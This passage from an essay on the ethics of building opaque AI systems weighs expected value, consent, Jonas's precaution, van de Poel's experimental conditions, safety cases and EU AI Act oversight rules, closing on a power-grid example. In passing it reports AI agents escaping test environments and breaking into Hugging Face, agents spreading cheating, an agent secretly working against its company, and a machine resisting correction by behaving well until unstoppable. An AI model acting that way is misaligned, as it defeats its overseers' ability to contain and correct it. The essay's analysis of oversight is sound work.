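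Building a dangerous system can cause harm even if it is never released, because AI agents can act while their developers are still training and testing them. OpenAI never planned to release the research model whose agents broke into Hugging Face. Building still seems easier to justify than release, since a program that nobody runs usually hurts no one, and researchers may have to build a system to find out how dangerous it is.

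It isn't clear that the law covers AI agents that escape during testing. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had got out of test environments. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption in the EU's AI Act excludes this kind of testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the Act mainly regulates the sale and use of AI systems, even though these systems can do damage before they are sold.

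Builders' design choices also affect how well other people can control a system later. Wallach (2015) suggests in *A Dangerous Master* that engineers should treat responsibility as a design requirement, much as they already check that a component won't overheat. If they had to say in advance who would answer for a failure, they might choose a design that people could control better. A company that waits until the system is built to decide who is responsible may find that nobody can reasonably be held responsible.

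### Deciding before the facts are in

Textbook moral dilemmas leave out most of this uncertainty. In the Moral Machine, an online survey from MIT, people chose whom a self-driving car should hit if it couldn't avoid hitting someone. They knew exactly who would die in each case.

Engineers designing a driverless car have to decide in advance, perhaps years before a crash, how it should act in every situation it might meet, whereas a human driver can use judgment on the spot. The engineers don't know whether the car's cameras will recognise a pedestrian in heavy rain, how far it will skid, or which way the pedestrian will jump. If the car runs on a neural network, they can't even program in the choice they prefer. They need a way to decide when they can't list the possible outcomes, let alone say how likely each one is.

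People could wait until they know more about a new technology, but David Collingridge explained in 1980 why this can fail. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) summarizes his dilemma: people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do to society. By the time they know, they may depend on it too heavily to change it. Opacity makes both problems worse, because people can foresee less at the start and may later be afraid to change the program, like the operators of the patchwork systems that worried Weizenbaum.

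Wallach thinks the dilemma is too simple, because every technology passes through "inflection points" at which a small intervention can change its course. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that human genes could not be patented, when people believed that 44 per cent of them already were. This shows that late interventions can work, but a court can strike down patents with a single ruling, and replacing the software that a country's banks run on would be harder.

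### Adding up benefits and harms

The most familiar way to decide is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. Its great advantage is that it counts the harm of not building. If a program would detect cancer in villages that have no pathologist, the calculation includes the deaths that will result if officials block it.

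The trouble is that the answer can depend on a number nobody knows. Suppose a system would save 100 lives a year, but each year there is a chance *q* that it fails and kills a million people. On average, it would save

100 − 1,000,000*q*

lives a year, which is positive only if *q* is below 1 in 10,000. If *q* is one in a million, the system saves 99 lives a year on average. If *q* is 1 in 1,000, it kills 900 more people than it saves. By the 3/*n* rule, a track record could show that *q* was below 1 in 10,000 only after 30,000 years without a failure.

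Van de Poel therefore requires only that it be reasonable to expect some benefit to society, not that the benefits outweigh the risks, and relies on other conditions to limit the harm. A defender of the calculation could point out that people must decide anyway, so they have to act on their best estimate of *q*. But if reasonable estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, an optimist and a pessimist will each get the answer they started with. The calculation also doesn't account for who gains and who loses. The insurer's savings from its inexplicable model could outweigh the harm to the woman it refused, but that would give her no reason to accept the harm.

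### Asking the people at risk

Doctors deal with this last problem by asking patients whether they want to take part in a trial. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a philosophy blog, asks why people are so much more relaxed about technology. A new cancer drug would need a decade of trials, but nobody demanded any before Apple launched the iPhone, even though the consequences of nearly everyone having a smartphone were uncertain. In a 1983 textbook, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as a kind of social experiment and proposed that it, too, should require informed consent.

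Van de Poel explains why informed consent is difficult to get. A drug mainly affects the patient who takes it, but an explosion at a chemical plant affects everyone nearby. If all of them had to agree, any one could veto the plant, however much good it would do. They also couldn't give *informed* consent to risks that nobody had identified. Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a group of representatives could consent for people with similar interests. They didn't make clear whether the group had to be unanimous, and if a majority is enough, the minority hasn't consented.

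A veto is also one-sided, because it protects people from what others do but not from what they fail to do. For example, the villager who will die without the cancer program has no chance to veto its absence.

Van de Poel replaces individual consent with approval by democratically legitimate bodies. Kevin Esvelt, who works on gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through wild populations), is also willing to let the public decide whether to go ahead. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Socrates Untenured*, this has annoyed colleagues who fear that an ill-informed public will hold up research. Their objection is weaker for opaque systems, because the public is at less of a disadvantage if experts can't explain the system either. Experts can still judge how well it has been working.

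### Jonas and the worse forecast

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that modern technology had made some gambles wrong whatever the odds, because people could now destroy the conditions for human life and their power to act had outgrown their ability to predict the results. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he therefore told people to "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss" (recounted in Dinneen, 2014, *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*). He based this advice on an absolute prohibition against gambling with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole.

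In the essay *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas also argued that people have a duty to seek knowledge that matches the power of their actions. Building an opaque system makes this duty harder to fulfill, because the system increases what people can do without increasing what they understand.

Jonas's rule is stricter than the precautionary principle that governments use. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, explains that the principle lets officials act against a danger before scientists have proved it, and that officials then adjust their measures as they learn more. For Jonas, it is enough that the worst could happen. His rule avoids the problem with *q* because nobody has to estimate it.

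But if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to rule out a choice, the rule seems to forbid both building a very capable AI and not building it. The AI might destroy humanity, or it might stop a pandemic that would otherwise do so. A follower of Jonas could reasonably reply that one of these forecasts is much better supported than the other, but this reply depends on the judgments about probability that the rule was supposed to avoid.

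Jonas's politics also worry some readers. He wondered whether only a tyranny, perhaps helped by a "noble lie", could make people live within nature's limits. Dinneen thinks he said this to frighten people into changing while they still had a choice. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith* quotes Jonas defending alarming predictions in this way: "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", so it would be unjust to mock the alarmists if things turned out well. This is fair, but it makes the alarmists' record hard to judge, because a warning heeded in time can look just like one that was never true.

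### Technology as an experiment

Van de Poel starts from the idea that nobody can discover all of a new technology's effects without introducing it. Whoever does so is running an experiment on society, whether or not they call it one. To work out when such an experiment is acceptable, he went through the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American rules for research on human beings. He sorted their requirements under four principles of medical ethics and rewrote them for technologies whose dangers may be unknown. The result was 16 conditions, which come to roughly this:

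- **Avoid harm.** Learn what you can by other means first, such as laboratory tests. Then start small, monitor the results, contain the risks, and be willing and able to stop. Don't let people become locked in to the technology, and don't weaken society's ability to recover from surprises.
- **Do good.** Have reason to expect a benefit to society, and settle who is responsible for what.
- **Respect people's autonomy.** Inform those affected, get democratic approval, and let people influence the experiment and withdraw from it.
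- **Be fair.** Protect vulnerable people, share the risks and benefits fairly, and reverse any harm or, if that is impossible, compensate for it.

The condition about recovery comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that people who concentrate on preventing the dangers they foresee may become worse at coping with the ones they don't. Van de Poel doesn't intend the conditions as a checklist, and a stronger moral reason can override any of them. This makes them flexible but leaves it unclear what to do if, say, the delay from starting small would lead to thousands of deaths.

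Small steps also reveal only the harms that show up on a small scale. A trial with a single AI agent, for instance, would have missed the cheating that spread between Vaid's agents. Van de Poel points out that people have more than fifty years' experience of running nuclear power stations but very little of storing waste that will be dangerous for thousands of years. If a machine could resist correction, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, it might behave well in every trial until nobody could stop it. Van de Poel's conditions would forbid that experiment, but only if the people running it realised in time that they might be unable to end it.

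### "Someone else will build it"

Developers often say that if they don't build a dangerous system, someone else will. Weizenbaum rejected this as an excuse, but a more serious version of the argument is that a careful company that gives up leaves the work to careless ones.

Suppose that a careful company's machine would have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's would have a 10 per cent chance. If only the rival builds one, the risk is 10 per cent. If the careful company builds one and the rival then drops out, the risk falls to 5 per cent. But if both build, and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

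1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.145,

or 14.5 per cent. So the careful company reduces the danger only if its machine keeps the rival from building another, perhaps by taking its customers, or if it can make the rival's machine safer. Otherwise it adds to the danger, and the rival may also start to hurry. Every company in the race can believe that it is the careful one, too. If they all expect the others to go ahead, that is a better reason for them to seek an agreement than for each of them to build.

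### Testing the person who decides

Even with a good test, the person who applies it may not understand what they are approving. Developers increasingly defend such decisions with a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Barrett and colleagues fear that people will sign safety cases they haven't really understood, and in August 2026 they proposed a way to check for this.

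The person deciding would have to show that she understands four things: the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, what would follow from a wrong decision, and why this is the right decision to be considering at all. For each of them, she would have to:

- trace how the conclusion follows from the evidence;
- explain it in her own words;
- predict what would change if, for example, one piece of evidence turned out to be weak;
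- challenge it with plausible objections;
- say how it might need to be revised.

Examiners could ask her to defend the argument without help from an AI, or give her a convincing but faulty AI-written argument and see whether she finds the mistake.

The person making the decision wouldn't have to understand everything herself. She could rely on experts for some parts if she said which parts and why she trusted those experts. She would also keep a register of what she didn't understand, noting how well she grasped each item and whether the decision depended on it. For instance, she might not need to know how a test works if only the result matters. If the decision depended on something she didn't grasp, she would have to learn it, justify relying on someone who understands it, or decline to decide.

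A team of four tried the method over 12 weeks, playing experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wanted an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write its software. The team considered the danger that the agent might secretly work against the company, and began with a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its models couldn't do serious harm this way.

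The team found that RobotCorp couldn't rely on this argument because it assumed Google's own oversight of its models, which customers don't get when they buy one. The argument also ruled out only "severe" harm, which reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. The team gave the agent a narrower job and designed more controls. Even then, the team changed the question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more controls and evidence. This is a good sign for the method, because one that only produced paperwork would probably have left the original plan unchanged.

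But the team only sketched how the method might apply to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. It had no evidence yet that the new controls would work, and it never gave anyone its tests of understanding, so nobody knows whether a busy executive could pass them or whether those who pass make better decisions. Barrett and colleagues also ask how far deference can go. A chief executive may rely on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on safety engineers. With a neural network, even the engineers can't fully explain the system, though they may understand the controls around it.

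### What regulators and companies do

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, notice when it behaves oddly, avoid trusting it too readily, override its results, and stop it. These requirements are mostly about control, and they don't include explaining how a neural network reaches its results.

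Companies don't have to comply with this duty yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that July the EU published an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, the human oversight rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act When Does It Become Enforceable Now* (2026) notes that the delay gives the standards committee time to write the detailed standards. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and objects that the delay only gives the EU more time without changing those demands. People who think the Act demands too little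 object that companies can run opaque systems for another 16 months without this duty.

The Commission gained powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, on 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026) that the Commission can evaluate these models, restrict their sale, and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can therefore inspect a model long before Article 14 requires anyone to oversee the model's use in a power grid.

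Developers have also set limits for themselves. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described a wider pause from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It has also introduced safety cases, and it reviews each model before staff may use it and again before release.

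These measures meet several of van de Poel's conditions, because they contain the risk, proceed in stages and allow the company to stop. But the 35 seconds only start once someone gives the order to stop, and someone has to notice the problem first, which took OpenAI more than a week in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also decides for itself whether its experiments should continue, so they lack the democratic approval that van de Poel requires.

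On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted this. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If that is right, one company can do very little alone to slow the field. But the estimate covers only timing, and the delay could still be worthwhile if it makes Anthropic's next model safer.

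### An opaque system for a power grid

Suppose the company that runs a country's power grid wants a neural network to control the grid. The network would adjust voltages and decide which power stations run, faster than people can, but nobody could explain its choices. Suppose also that engineers expect it to save €300 million a year by preventing small outages and wasting less wind and solar power. If it failed badly, the country could be without electricity for weeks, at a cost of €300 billion.

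The company can train the network on a simulated grid, cut off from the real one, without endangering anyone. None of the tests gives the company a strong reason not to build the network, but they lead to different conclusions about how to use it.

| Test | Network advises, staff decide | Network runs one region, old controls stay ready | Network runs the whole grid, old control room closes |
|---|---|---|---|
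| **Expected benefit and harm** | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the simulator is accurate |
| **Consent of everyone at risk** | Hardly needed if staff really decide | No | No |
| **Jonas's rule** | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| **Van de Poel's conditions** | Yes | Yes, with public approval | No |
| **Barrett's register** | Yes | Yes, if engineers can contain a failure | No |

Weighing expected benefits against expected harms gives the strongest case for the network. If the simulated grid runs for 10,000 years without a collapse, the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk is about 3 in 10,000 a year. The expected cost is then at most €90 million a year, far less than the savings. But this assumes that the simulator resembles the real grid. One built before the Iberian blackout might have left out the kind of failure that caused it. If the real risk were 1 in 500 a year, the expected cost would be €600 million,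 and the network would no longer be justified. It would therefore be sensible to gather better evidence by trying the network in one region first. It would also be sensible to subtract the risk of a collapse under the present system, since the Iberian grid failed with people in the control room.

If everybody had to consent, one householder could stop even the regional trial. A householder who objects also can't easily leave the grid, unless she can afford to produce and store her own electricity. A parliament could approve the network for its own voters, but grids cross borders. A failure in Spain can black out Portugal, whose voters don't elect the Spanish parliament.

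Jonas's absolute prohibition doesn't apply, because a blackout in one country wouldn't endanger humanity. He would still advise taking the forecast of a long collapse more seriously than the promised savings, which is a reason to keep the control room open. But without better control, the grid might not be able to handle enough wind and solar power, and climate change would get worse. Jonas was especially worried about slow ecological catastrophe, so his rule could also be a reason to use the network.

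Van de Poel's conditions support expanding in stages, starting with a region that engineers can disconnect from the rest. Closing the old control room would make it harder for the country to return to the old system or recover from a failure. But a one-region trial can't show how failures would spread between regions, so the company will have to rely partly on the simulator again when the second region joins.

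The head of the company might put two items in her register of things she doesn't understand. The first is how the network chooses a voltage. That may not matter if separate equipment keeps the voltage within safe limits, though this is harder than limiting an insulin pump, because automatic protection can help a blackout spread, as it did in Iberia. The second is what the network would do if several disturbances happened at once. The decision to hand over the whole grid depends on that, and there is no expert she can defer to. Nor can anyone test it realistically on the live grid. Parnas refused to work on missile defence partly because it couldn't be tested realistically either.

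From December 2027, Article 14 of the EU AI Act would require that someone be able to stop the network. A stop button would help little in a collapse as fast as the 2025 Iberian blackout, or if staff were out of practice or had no working controls to switch back to. The argument that someone else will build it anyway doesn't apply here, because a rival can't run a second national grid.

The company should therefore use the network only for advice at first, then try it in one region, while keeping the old controls and people who practise using them. It shouldn't hand over the whole grid until it has much better evidence about how failures would spread. Some people will suffer outages that the network could have prevented, but the company can measure that harm every year and reconsider. If it handed over the whole grid now, it might not learn how badly it had misjudged the network until the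 grid had collapsed.
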